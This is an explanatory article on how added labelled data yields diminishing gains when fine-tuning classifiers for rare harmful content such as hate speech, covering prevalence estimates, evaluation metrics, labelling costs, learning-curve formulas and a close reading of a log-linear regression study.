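# Diminishing returns from labelled data when fine-tuning classifiers for rare harmful content

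## Harmful-content classifiers and how they are scored

A harmful-content classifier is a program that scores how likely each post, comment or message is to belong to a forbidden class, such as hate speech or threats. Developers usually make one by further training an existing language model on examples that people have labelled. The first few hundred labels improve the classifier a great deal. Later labels each cost about as much but improve it less and less. This pattern, called diminishing returns, matters more here than in most classification work because harmful items are rare and reading them can hurt the people who label them.

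### From language model to classifier

To pre-train a language model, developers fit the parameters of a neural network (its adjustable numbers) to a very large body of unlabelled text, often by having the network predict missing words. BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, is the best-known of the compact models that moderation work relies on. A pre-trained model converts a piece of text into a list of numbers that captures much of its wording and meaning.

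To turn this into a classifier, a developer adds a small output layer that reduces the list to one score between 0 and 1, then gathers labelled examples. A label is a judgement, usually by a person, of whether an item belongs to the harmful class. Items that belong to it are positives, and all others are negatives.

Fine-tuning is the further training of the pre-trained model on these examples. The training program scores an example, measures how far the score is from the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the gap. The usual measure is cross-entropy, which for an item with score p is −log p if the item is a positive and −log(1 − p) if it is a negative. A confident mistake therefore increases the cross-entropy far more than a hesitant one. The program normally goes through the whole set several times. The classifier learns to recognise hate speech from the labels, without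 being given a written rule. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes this traditional method as inferring a decision boundary indirectly from a large number of labelled examples.

The operator picks a decision threshold, say 0.5, and the system flags every post that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful posts but also flags more innocent ones.

Developers evaluate a classifier by comparing its output with the labels on a held-out test set, a group of labelled items not used in training. Without this set, a model that had only memorised its training examples would look excellent. In *Is More Data Better?*, a study of how few labels abuse detection needs, Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) drew training examples from pools of 20,000 comments or tweets and scored each classifier on 5,000 others. Where labels are scarcer, researchers often split the data several times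 and average the results, so that the score does not depend on one lucky split.

Large general-purpose models can now classify harmful content from a written policy without fine-tuning, but fine-tuned classifiers can still be more accurate and cheaper to run. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the technical report on two models built to apply written policies, reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform these models. OpenAI also uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its own policy-applying model assesses. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that fine-tuned compact models matched or beat prompted large ones at a tenth to a hundredth of the running cost. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026)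 also treats compact fine-tuned models as the relevant ones for deployment.

Such accuracy comparisons soon go out of date, and platforms already use large models. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), deploying them helped cut the share of Facebook views that were of nudity and sexual activity from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in half a year. Lower running cost looks like a more lasting reason than accuracy to keep fine-tuning small classifiers, at least for a platform that has to score everything its users post.

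### How rare the positives are

Prevalence, the share of positives in a body of content, is tiny for hate speech on large platforms. *NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, cites estimates from 0.003% to 0.7%, depending on the platform and period. In the study's own random sample of 30,000 tweets, 49 (0.16%) were hateful. The widest independent measurement, in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), used random samples in eight languages from a single day of Twitter in September 2022. On average, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French.

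Platforms tend to count views instead of posts when they measure how common harmful content is. Facebook (2019) explained that a post people see a million times should be a million times more likely to enter the sample. By this measure, Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) put hate speech at 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views in the third quarter of 2020. Other kinds of harm fall in a similar range. Meta reports that violent and graphic content made up 20 or 21 of every 10,000 Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026.

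Few platforms publish prevalence figures, and *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found them only from Facebook, YouTube and Snap. These figures depend on labels, so they change when the labelling changes. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in how the company trained its reviewers and organised their work.

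Prevalence figures for hate speech are disputed. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* points out that Facebook's removals of hate speech fell by 79% after Meta changed its rules in January 2025, while the published prevalence hardly changed. The Institute, a campaign group, thinks the metric may be missing much of the hate speech. It also mentions that the earlier removals may have been mostly of posts that hardly anyone would have seen, which a measure based on views would barely register.

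Research datasets contain a much higher proportion of harmful content than random samples do. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) lists five earlier collections of tweets in which between 5% and 31% of items are hateful; the share in its own dataset is 14%. The two collections that Kirk and colleagues started from contain 12% and 32% abuse. Most dataset builders search for tweets containing known slurs and label those, because a random sample yields almost no positives. A dataset with 31% positives has nearly 200 times the concentration of hate in the random Nigerian sample, and scores from such datasets greatly overstate how well a classifier will perform on real traffic.

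### Scoring a classifier

In an invented test set of 10,000 posts, 50 are positives, a prevalence of 0.5%. At the chosen threshold, the classifier flags 80 posts, of which 30 are positives. A confusion matrix is a table of such counts that compares the classifier's decisions with the labels.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 30 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 50 |
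| Negatives | 50 (false positives) | 9,900 (true negatives) | 9,950 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all items on which the classifier and the labels agree, which here is 9,930 of 10,000, or 99.3%. A program that never flags anything would find no hate speech but have a higher accuracy, 99.5%, because it would agree with the labels on all 9,950 negatives.

This happens with real models too. Rahman and colleagues tested a BERT classifier on 309 tweets that contained no known hate words, 15 of which were hateful. Their published percentages imply that it found 4 of the hateful tweets, missed 11 and wrongly flagged 11 harmless ones. Its accuracy was 92.9%, lower than the 95.1% it would have scored by flagging nothing.

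More useful measures look at one part of the table at a time:

- The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of positives that the classifier flags: 30 of 50, or 60%.
- The false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags: 50 of 9,950, or about 0.5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are positives: 30 of 80, or 37.5%.

Even with a false positive rate of 0.5%, most flagged posts are harmless, because there are 199 harmless posts for every harmful one.

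Kirk and colleagues note that false negatives leave users exposed to abuse, while false positives restrict what people can say. Recall reflects the first kind of error and precision the second, and a good score on one is little guide to the other. For instance, Meta reports that its enforcement precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, but these figures don't show how much violating content stayed up.

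F1 combines the two in a single number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, the F1 is 2 × 0.375 × 0.60 / 0.975, or 0.46. F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A program that flagged every post would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.005. The ordinary average of those is 0.50, but the F1 is 0.01.

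Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. In the example, the positives have an F1 of 0.46 and the negatives, when treated as the class to find, have an F1 of 0.996, so the macro F1 is 0.73. Kirk and colleagues score their classifiers this way, as do many others in the field. When the harmful class is rare, a program that never flags anything still gets about 0.50, so only the upper half of the scale is useful. Since the F1 of the negatives is already close to 1, nearly all further progress comes from the positives, and raising their F1 by 10 points raises the macro F1 by about 5. The average can also hide poor performance on the rare class, as with the BERT classifier above, whose macro F1 of 61% combines an F1 of 96% on harmless tweets with 27% on hateful ones.

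Unlike these numbers, average precision does not depend on where the operator sets the threshold. It is precision averaged over all levels of recall as the decision threshold is lowered. To compute it, one sorts the test items from highest score to lowest, calculates the precision down to each positive, and averages the results. If a test set has four positives, at ranks 1, 2, 5 and 10, the precisions are 1, 1, 3/5 and 4/10, and the average precision is 0.75. A random ordering scores roughly the prevalence, about 0.005 in the 10,000-post example, so even a modest-looking value can be far above chance when positives are rare.

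This ranking measure suits rare classes because it rewards putting positives near the top and gives no credit for the many easy negatives at the bottom. It also fits how platforms use scores, which is to decide what human reviewers look at first. In their study of eight languages, Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall, but about half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. Those classifiers would look useless under a yes-or-no measure, but they deserve the partial credit they get from a ranking measure, because a reviewer who starts at the top of the list will find far more hate than one who reads at random.

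### What a label costs

Rahman and colleagues paid crowd workers about $5,000 to label 9,667 tweets, or roughly 52 cents per tweet, with three workers judging each one. Almost half of the tweets were used in pilot rounds to improve the instructions, and the team later discarded 274 more because the workers' answers contradicted one another. That left 4,725 tweets in the final dataset, so each usable label cost a little over a dollar in pay alone.

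Collecting three judgements per item is common, because a single annotator is too unreliable on such contentious material. Tonneau and colleagues' eight-language study, which also covered four English-speaking countries, needed 1.6 million judgements for 540,000 tweets. It employed 36 trained native speakers at $5 to $24 an hour, depending on country and experience. Supervision added to the cost, because the team hid known positives in every batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the whole batch back when an annotator missed one. The lead author also checked every tweet that anyone had marked as hateful.

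Rarity raises the cost of finding each positive example. When the same team simulated the work of human moderators, it assumed a deliberately cautious pace of 100 tweets an hour, at $20 an hour. Three readings of one tweet then cost 60 cents. At a prevalence of 0.29%, a random sample contains one hateful tweet in about 345, so each positive would take about ten hours of reading and cost about $200. The Nigerian study's random sample took about 90,000 judgements to produce 49 positives, and Tonneau and colleagues say that their budget did not allow for more.

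Labelling can also harm annotators. Kirk and colleagues name vicarious trauma, distress from repeated exposure to other people's suffering, as a risk of labelling abuse. Rahman and colleagues knew of no study of how frequent exposure to hate speech affects annotators, but they cited research linking repeated experience of hate speech to low self-esteem and symptoms of trauma, and a report of nightmares among annotators who had only been labelling news articles. This evidence is enough to take the risk seriously but too limited to quantify it. Projects can screen and brief their annotators and let them withdraw at any time, as the eight-language study did, and can reduce the exposure itself by asking for fewer labels.

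Language models are starting to make labelling cheaper. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report that using a model to label content at Pinterest cut the cost of a thousand labels by about 95%, with an F1 within about half a percent of human reviewers'. Pinterest used the labels to measure prevalence, not to train a classifier, and its policy experts still have to read and label the reference sets used to check the model.

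Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled posts and a classifier with a macro F1 of 0.73. Labelling another 1,000 posts at 60 cents each would cost $600, and three people would have to read them. The score might rise to 0.80 or only to 0.735, so the team would like to estimate the gain before paying.

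## The learning curve and why it flattens

To predict how much the next 1,000 labels will improve its classifier, the team needs to know how the classifier's score has changed with the number of labels so far. A learning curve shows this by plotting the score on a fixed test set against the number of labelled training examples. The team can draw one from the labels it already has by training separate classifiers on 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 of them and scoring each on that test set.

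Each training-set size needs several classifiers, because a random sample of 125 posts may happen to contain unusually helpful or unhelpful examples. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021), a review of the field, defines the curve as an average over all possible training sets of a given size. In practice, researchers average a limited number of draws. In *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines*, Partin, Brettin and colleagues (2020) split each dataset at random 20 times and usually trained on ten sizes per split, or 200 models per curve. Within a split, each training set contained all the smaller ones, as it would in a project that keeps adding to its data.

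Many researchers also use "learning curve" for a plot of performance against training steps, which Viering and Loog call a training curve. Both kinds of curve usually rise and then flatten. Mohr and van Rijn (2022) explain in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* that the program goes over the same examples repeatedly along a training curve but gets new ones along a learning curve. If a training curve has gone flat after five passes over 1,000 posts, a sixth pass is probably pointless, but another 1,000 posts might still help a lot.

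### Three regions

Partin and colleagues divide a typical learning curve into three regions: near-chance performance, steady improvement and a plateau.

With very few labels, a classifier does about as well as guessing. When positives are rare, it may flag nothing, giving it a macro F1 of about 0.50. The learning curve's flat start can be partly due to the choice of metric. The classifier may already be ranking positives higher, which would raise average precision but leave macro F1 unchanged. Novikov (2026) makes the general point in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* that a pass-or-fail scale can make smooth improvement look like a jump.

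Performance then improves steadily and approaches a plateau as more labels of the same kind are added. *SeaAlert* (2026) shows this pattern in classifiers that grade the severity of maritime distress messages. The macro F1 of RoBERTa, a compact language model similar to BERT, rose quickly and levelled off at 0.73 to 0.74 after about half of the training data. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, levelled off near 0.70. The training messages were synthetic, and real ones are probably more varied, so a curve for real messages might flatten later.

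A curve approaches its plateau gradually, so where the plateau starts depends partly on how it is defined. Mohr and van Rijn define a saturation point, after which performance stays within a small distance of its limit. They also define a "pre-exponential point", after which multiplying the data by a fixed factor, such as two, improves performance by less than a chosen amount. The pre-exponential point is easier to use when buying labels, because a team can look for it without knowing the limit. Neither point is reliable for every curve, because some curves flatten in the middle and then improve again.

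### The power law

The standard formula for the improving part of the curve and the plateau is a power law with an offset:

error(n) = a·n^(−b) + c

Here n is the number of labels, and the three other quantities are constants that researchers estimate from the measured points.

- c is the error that remains however many labels the team adds, so it sets the height of the plateau.
- a sets the size of the reducible part of the error, a·n^(−b).
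- b sets how fast the reducible part shrinks. It usually lies between 0 and 1.

The formula does not cover the near-chance region, and Partin and colleagues warn that including points from there can spoil the fit. Researchers still use the formula for fine-tuning. For example, *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) fits it to a language model's loss as the amount of target-task data grows.

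Suppose the team measures error as 1 minus the macro F1, and that the error with n labels is an^(−b) + c, where a = 3.16, b = 0.5 and c = 0.17. At 1,000 labels, the reducible part, an^(−b), is 3.16/√1,000, or 0.10. Adding c gives a total error of 0.27, which corresponds to the team's macro F1 of 0.73. Doubling n multiplies the reducible part by 2^(−0.5), or 0.71, whatever the starting number of labels. At 2,000 labels the reducible part is 0.071 and the macro F1 is 0.759; at 4,000 they are 0.05 and 0.78.

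At 60 cents a label, doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 labels costs $600 and gains 2.9 points, and doubling again to 4,000 costs $1,200 and gains 2.1. The gain per label falls faster than the gain per doubling because each doubling takes twice as many labels as the one before. An extra label at 4,000 labels reduces the error by an eighth as much as one at 1,000.

Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/b) times as many labels, which is 4 times as many if b is 0.5 but 32 times if b is 0.2. Viering and Loog report that Hestness and colleagues found exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 for large neural networks in translation, language modelling, and image and speech recognition. At 0.35, halving the reducible error takes about 7 times the data, and at 0.07 about 20,000 times. Those networks learned from far larger datasets than moderation teams have, so the figures may not carry over to fine-tuning, but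 they show how widely b can vary.

### Exponential and logarithmic forms

Two other formulas are common. In the exponential form, error(n) = a·e^(−bn) + c, each additional batch of a given size removes the same fraction of the reducible error. *SpiderNets* (2025) uses it for models that predict how frightening people find images, trained on 50 to 313 pictures. In the logarithmic form, error(n) = c − a·ln(n), each doubling of n removes the same amount of error, and the curve never plateaus. *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026) fits logarithmic curves to the accuracy of motion-sensor classifiers at ten training sizes. The log-linear fit, a straight-line regression of performance on the logarithm of the number of labels, has the same form.

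The table shows the macro F1 that each formula predicts for the team. All three give the same score at 500 and 1,000 labels, and the exponential has the same plateau as the power law.

| Labels | Power law | Exponential | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.689 | 0.689 | 0.689 |
| 1,000 | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| 2,000 | 0.759 | 0.780 | 0.771 |
| 4,000 | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.813 |
| 8,000 | 0.795 | 0.829 | 0.854 |
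| 128,000 | 0.821 | 0.830 | 1.020 |

At 2,000 labels the predictions differ by about two points, which may be no more than the variation between random draws. They diverge with more labels. The exponential gets within one point of its plateau at about 4,300 labels, while the power law takes 100,000. The logarithmic curve eventually predicts a macro F1 above 1, which is impossible. Viering and Loog consider the logarithmic form suspect because most performance measures have an upper limit. It can still describe the middle of a curve well.

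The choice of axis also affects how flat a curve looks. On a linear axis that runs to 8,000 labels, the power-law column rises steeply in the first eighth of the width and gains its last 1.5 points across the whole right half, which most people would call a plateau. A logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same width, so the same numbers form a gentle bend that is still rising at the right-hand edge. Viering and Loog suggest logarithmic axes partly because a linear one can hide small but real gains. A linear axis can also make a purely logarithmic curve appear to approach a limit when it has none.

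On a log-log plot with error on the vertical axis, a power law with c = 0 is a straight line with slope −b, and a positive c makes the line flatten towards the right. Partin and colleagues plotted the same results on linear and logarithmic axes, and all three regions were visible only on the logarithmic plot.

### Why each label adds less

A classifier's error has three parts, and more labels reduce only one of them. Novikov starts with the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on the task. The approximation error is the gap between that and the lowest error that the chosen kind of model could achieve. The estimation error is the additional error from training on a limited number of examples. It shrinks as n grows, while the other two parts stay constant and together make up c.

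Estimation error shrinks more and more slowly as examples are added, for the same reason that opinion polls gain less precision from each extra respondent. Suppose a word is abusive in half of its uses, and a classifier has to estimate that share from labelled examples. The typical error of the estimate is 0.5/√n, which is 10 percentage points with 25 examples, 5 points with 100 and 2.5 points with 400. A real classifier estimates many such quantities at once. Classical learning theory guarantees a similar rate, with estimation error falling at least about as fast as 1/√n, or roughly 1/n if some available classifier makes no mistakes. These guarantees cover the worst case, and Viering and Loog note that actual curves can fall much faster.

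New examples also overlap with old ones. Viering and Loog describe work by Williams and Vivarelli on Gaussian process regression, a method that predicts a value from nearby training points. Early on, the points lie far apart, and each reduces the uncertainty by about the same amount. Later points land close to earlier ones and reduce it less.

Then there is the long tail of rare patterns. A pattern here could be a particular slur, a coded phrase or a stereotype about some group. In the simplest version of Novikov's model, pattern k appears in a random post with probability p_k, and the classifier handles the pattern correctly once it has seen a single labelled example. The chance that n labelled posts include no example of pattern k is (1 − p_k)^n. The share of future posts that the classifier cannot yet handle is therefore

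error(n) = Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^n

where the sum runs over all patterns.

If there are K equally common patterns, the expected share of posts the classifier cannot handle after n labels is (1 − 1/K)^n, or about e^(−n/K), so it falls exponentially. With 100 patterns, that share is 37% after 100 labels, 1.8% after 400 and practically zero after 1,600.

Word frequencies in ordinary language are far less even. They roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a few items are very common and a great many are rare. Suppose that p_k is proportional to k^(−(1+β)), where k is the pattern's rank and β is a positive number. The power law then follows in three steps:

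1. After n labels, the classifier has probably met the patterns whose probability is above about 1/n. Those are the patterns up to a rank of roughly n^(1/(1+β)).
2. The combined probability of all patterns beyond rank k is roughly proportional to k^(−β).
3. Putting the rank from step 1 into step 2 gives an error proportional to n^(−β/(1+β)), which is a power law.

With β = 1 the exponent is 1/2, and the classifier cannot handle 6.9% of posts after 100 labels, 3.5% after 400 and 1.7% after 1,600. At first it does far better than in the even case, because a few patterns cover most posts. But each quadrupling of the labels only halves the share of posts it cannot handle.

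Novikov points out that researchers studying large neural networks independently arrived at the same exponent. I would not give this agreement much weight, because the model is very simple. It does not generalise from one pattern to another, as Novikov acknowledges, whereas a pre-trained language model that has seen one slur may well recognise a related one. Other mechanisms also produce power laws, including a mixture of many exponential processes that run at different speeds. A team therefore can't conclude from a power law that rare kinds of abuse are limiting its classifier. Reading the posts that the classifier gets wrong would provide better evidence.

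Finally, some error remains however many labels there are. The whole learning curve is known exactly for a toy problem in Viering and Loog's review. Items lie evenly on a line from 0 to 1, and an item at position x is positive with probability x. The classifier copies the label of the nearest training example. Its error is 50% with one example and 34.4% with ten, and it cannot fall below 33.3%. The best possible rule, which calls everything above the midpoint positive, still errs 25% of the time because the classes overlap. So 25 percentage points of the plateau are unavoidable, and the other 8.3 come from the choice of method.

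In moderation, classes overlap when the same words are abusive in one conversation and friendly in another, and wrong labels add to the measured error. When performance is already close to this limit, Mohr and van Rijn advise collecting new kinds of information about each item rather than more items. For a hate speech classifier, that might mean including the preceding messages.

### Which form fits real curves

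Mohr and van Rijn find that the power law with an offset is by far the most prominent model, and that many researchers have recommended it for methods from decision trees to neural networks. Viering and Loog agree that it often fits well, but they are more sceptical about how much has been established and conclude that no single formula suits all learning curves.

Much of the support for a power law comes from older methods. Frey and Fisher found that it fitted the learning curves of decision trees best on 12 of 14 datasets, and Kolachina and colleagues preferred it in a study of 30 machine translation settings. For deep networks, Viering and Loog criticize the best-known studies for not testing any competing formula, so the power law is only a good candidate there.

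Some evidence favours other formulas over the power law. Brumen and colleagues fitted learning curves for C4.5, a decision-tree method, on 121 datasets. At least one formula fitted 86 of the curves well, and of these the exponential was best for 64 and the power law with an offset for 13. Singh found that the logarithm fitted best across four datasets, but did not try a power law with an offset.

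The closest recent comparison to fine-tuning on rare positives comes from medicine. In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) trained small output layers on top of pre-trained image models to detect 21 conditions in chest X-rays. A power law with an offset fitted the results consistently better than a straight line or an exponential. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random positive above a random negative, and constrained the fitted plateau to be at least 0.8. Several of the measured scores stayed well below that, so these fits are little help in estimating where the weaker classifiers would level off.

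A good fit also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Mohr and van Rijn distinguish the formula that best fits the points a team has already measured from the one that best predicts performance with larger training sets, and the two can differ.

### When more data makes performance worse

A measured curve often dips by chance, especially with only one or two classifiers per training-set size. Some curves fall even after averaging over many draws of the training data. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) describes three main settings in which this can happen.

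In peaking, also called double descent, the error falls, climbs to a peak and then falls again. The peak tends to appear where the number of examples roughly matches the model's capacity, for instance the number of inputs to a linear classifier. The fitted model is least stable there, and small estimation errors have large effects. Regularisation, which penalises extreme parameter values, can remove the peak if the developer tunes it carefully.

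In dipping, the error falls at first, then rises and never recovers. This can happen only when the model cannot represent the true pattern and training optimises something other than the evaluation measure. The second condition is routine in moderation, where developers train on cross-entropy and report F1. The first may matter less for large networks because they are flexible, but that is a guess.

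Adding examples can also raise error for a while, even when training optimises exactly the measure used for evaluation. Loog, Viering and Mey proved this for several standard measures of error. They constructed problems in which the rise can come at any number of examples, so the model's capacity does not explain it.

A little data can make a correct prediction worse. A learner that gives a fair coin even odds of heads or tails is already predicting as well as possible. After one flip, a standard Bayesian update moves its estimate of the probability of heads to 1/3 or 2/3, and the average cross-entropy rises from 0.69 to 0.75. With many more flips, the cross-entropy falls back toward 0.69.

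Researchers have disagreed about how common such curves are. Mohr and van Rijn call them exceptions. Some practitioners dismiss them as artificial, and Loog and Viering reply that nobody had shown they were absent from real problems. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured curves at closely spaced training-set sizes on 72 carefully chosen datasets, with 25 repeats each. About 14% of the curves either got significantly worse at some point or broke the pattern of diminishing returns. Dipping affected 7.1% and peaking 4.4%. Their test could produce up to 5% false alarms, so the true share may be lower. The later release, *Learning Curves Database 1.1*, adds more modern methods and puts the figure at about 15%.

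The rate depended heavily on the method. It was 5.3% for logistic regression, which is close to the false-alarm rate, and 27.9% for multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network. Putting the inputs on a common scale removed most of the problem for the perceptrons. All of these datasets were tables of measurements, so a moderation team can't use the figures to estimate how often the problem occurs with fine-tuned language models.

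Loog and Viering describe a simple safeguard. After training on more labels, the team compares the new classifier with the old one on separate validation data and switches only if the new one is significantly better. This makes a drop in performance unlikely, but the team may sometimes keep the old classifier when the new one is slightly better.

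## Regression on the logarithm of dataset size

A team that has scored classifiers at several training-set sizes can summarise the results by fitting a straight line to the scores against the logarithm of the number of labels. On such a line, every doubling of the labels adds the same number of points to the score. Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) fitted these lines to hate speech classifiers in five languages in *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*. The lines describe most of their results well, but badly overstate how much the last thousand labels helped.

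### The experiment

Röttger and colleagues wanted to find out how few labels a hate speech classifier needs in a language without large datasets. They used one existing Twitter dataset for each of Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic and Italian. They set aside 2,000 tweets from each dataset for testing and 500 as a development set, or 1,000 and 300 for the smaller Arabic dataset. From the rest they drew random training sets of 12 sizes, going up in tens from 10 to 50 tweets, then in hundreds from 100 to 500, with two larger sets of 1,000 and 2,000.

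The team repeated each draw with ten random seeds, the numbers that fix a computer's random choices. They did this for five kinds of model in each language, which made 3,000 classifiers in all:

- a monolingual model, pre-trained on the target language (for Spanish, RoBERTuito, which learned from social media posts)
- XLM-T, a multilingual model whose pre-training included 198 million tweets in more than 30 languages
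- three versions of XLM-T that the team first fine-tuned on 20,000 labelled English posts and then on the target language.

Of the three English datasets, one consists of posts that annotators wrote to fool hate speech classifiers, another of ordinary tweets, and the third of comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit.

The experiment used more labels than the training set sizes suggest. Each classifier went through its training set five times, and the team kept the version with the highest macro F1 on the development set after any of the five passes. Even a classifier trained on 10 tweets therefore benefited from 500 other labelled tweets, so a team with only 20 labels in total should not expect to match the scores at N = 20. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that development and test sets also cost money and expose annotators to harm.

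The datasets were also much richer in hate than a real platform, with between 12% (Hindi) and 42% (Italian) of tweets labelled hateful.

Macro F1 on the held-out test sets rose steeply up to about 200 labels and slowly after that. The monolingual Italian classifier averaged 0.40 with 20 labels, 0.73 with 200 and 0.79 with 2,000, so it gained 33 points from the first 180 extra labels and 6 from the next 1,800. Over the same increases, the multilingual model without any English tuning gained 25 points and then 6 in Portuguese.

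### The equation

To put a number on this slowdown, Röttger and colleagues ran a separate regression for each kind of model in each language:

F = β0 + β1·ln(N) + ε

F is the macro F1 of one trained classifier, N is the number of target-language labels it was trained on, and ε is the part of the score the line does not explain. Each regression uses 120 scores, one for each combination of 12 dataset sizes and ten seeds. Ordinary least squares estimates the intercept β0 and the slope β1 by minimizing the sum of the squared ε.

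For the monolingual Spanish model, the fitted equation is F = 0.2879 + 0.0792·ln(N). Doubling N raises ln(N) by ln 2, or 0.693, so the gain per doubling is β1·ln 2, which is 0.0549 here, or 5.49 points of macro F1. For the multilingual model first trained on the adversarial English posts, the equation is F = 0.5543 + 0.0363·ln(N), and the gain per doubling is 2.52 points.

The usual formula for the standard error of a slope assumes that the scores are equally noisy at every N, but here they were noisier at small N because small training sets differ more from one another than large ones do. The team therefore used HC3 standard errors, which estimate the noise from the residuals and make an extra allowance for points that strongly influence the fitted line. Every slope differed from zero at p < 0.001. This rules out the already implausible hypothesis that more labels made no difference, but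 it does not test whether the relationship is a straight line.

These standard errors also can't correct for overlap between the training sets. After the team set aside the test and development tweets, 2,450 Spanish tweets remained, so any two training sets of 2,000 must have shared at least 1,550. Hindi and Arabic each had fewer than 2,100 tweets left, so the ten largest training sets in each language were nearly identical. The scores at N = 2,000 would probably vary more if the classifiers had not shared training tweets.

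R² is the share of the variation in the 120 scores that the line accounts for. It was 92% for the monolingual Spanish model and 88% for the English-first one. Röttger and colleagues call R² "generally very high", though it ranges from 8% to 94% across their regressions. The lowest value is for a Hindi classifier, tuned first on English tweets, whose average score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59. When labels make so little difference, most of the variation in scores is random variation between seeds, so R² is low even if the line has the right shape.

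Some rows in the published regression table appear to be labelled with the wrong language. Refitting the monolingual averages gives slopes of about 0.030 for Hindi, 0.060 for Arabic and 0.086 for Italian, but the table lists 0.061, 0.087 and 0.029. The numbers match if the row labelled Hindi is really Arabic, the one labelled Arabic is Italian, and the one labelled Italian is Hindi. The same shift affects two of the English-first models, but not the one tuned on adversarial posts, and the Spanish and Portuguese rows are correct throughout. Röttger's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, reprints the table with the same labels. With the labels corrected, tuning on English reduces the gain per doubling in Italian from 6.00 points to 1.89, rather than from 2.04 to 1.89 as the printed labels imply.

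### What the coefficients mean

The intercept β0 is the fitted score with one target-language label, because ln(1) = 0. Röttger and colleagues describe it as the expected score with no target-language labels, but the logarithm of zero is undefined, and the fitted line falls towards minus infinity as N approaches zero. The smallest training set had ten labels, so even the score at one label is an extrapolation. β0 is a rough guide to how well a model performs with very few labels, but the measured scores at N = 10 are a better one. They were 0.46 for the monolingual Spanish model and 0.63 for the English-first model.

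They also describe β1 as the gain from 1% more data, but a 1% increase adds β1·ln(1.01), or about β1/100. For the monolingual Spanish model, that is 0.08 of a point, not 8 points. Their figures for the gain per doubling are correct.

The marginal gain from one more label is the slope of the curve at N, which is β1/N. For the monolingual Spanish model it is 0.04 points at 200 labels and 0.004 points at 2,000.

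The paper sums up its result by saying that the benefits of more data "decrease exponentially". Novikov warns that calling a learning curve exponential means nothing unless one says what it is exponential in. Here the description is right if one counts in doublings, because the marginal gain halves each time the number of labels doubles. The gain does not fall exponentially with the number of labels itself. If it halved with every ten labels, as it does between 10 and 20, it would shrink by a factor of about 500,000 between 10 and 200 labels, and further labelling would be pointless. On the fitted line, it shrinks by a factor of 20 over that range.

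The quantity that really grows exponentially is the number of labels needed for each further point. To find it, let m be the number of extra labels that raises the fitted score by 0.01:

1. The gain from m extra labels is β1·ln(N + m) − β1·ln(N), which equals β1·ln((N + m)/N).
2. Setting this to 0.01 gives (N + m)/N = e^(0.01/β1).
3. So m = N·(e^(0.01/β1) − 1).

With β1 = 0.0792, the bracket is 0.135, so the next point takes about 27 labels at N = 200 and 269 at N = 2,000. Each point needs 13.5% more labels than the one before, so the twentieth point in a row needs about 11 times as many labels as the first. For the English-first model, the bracket is 0.317, and the next point takes 63 labels at N = 200 and 634 at N = 2,000.

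These estimates are only as accurate as the fitted line. The formula predicts that a model with 1,000 labels needs 135 more to gain one point, but the monolingual Spanish model gained about one point from 1,000 more.

### Tuning on English first

The English-first model needs more than twice as many Spanish labels per further point because it starts higher and finishes in nearly the same place as the other Spanish model. With 2,000 labels, the two reached 0.84 and 0.82. The shallower slope is therefore not a reason to reject the English-first model. English posts teach it some of what it would otherwise have to learn from the first Spanish labels, so those labels add less.

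Tuning on English first reduced the number of labels needed by about a hundred in Spanish and somewhat more in Portuguese. In Spanish, the English-first model reached 0.70 with 50 labels, while the monolingual model reached 0.66 with 100 and 0.72 with 200. In Portuguese, the English-first model did as well with 100 labels as the monolingual model did with 300. With only 20 labels, tuning on English first added up to 26 points. By 200 labels the models' scores had mostly converged, and with 2,000 the monolingual models were ahead by a statistically significant margin in Spanish, Arabic and Italian. On HateCheck, a separate suite of hand-written test cases, the model tuned on adversarial English posts led at every dataset size.

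The fitted lines for the two Spanish models cross at about 500 labels, although in the measured averages the monolingual model was already ahead at 300 labels.

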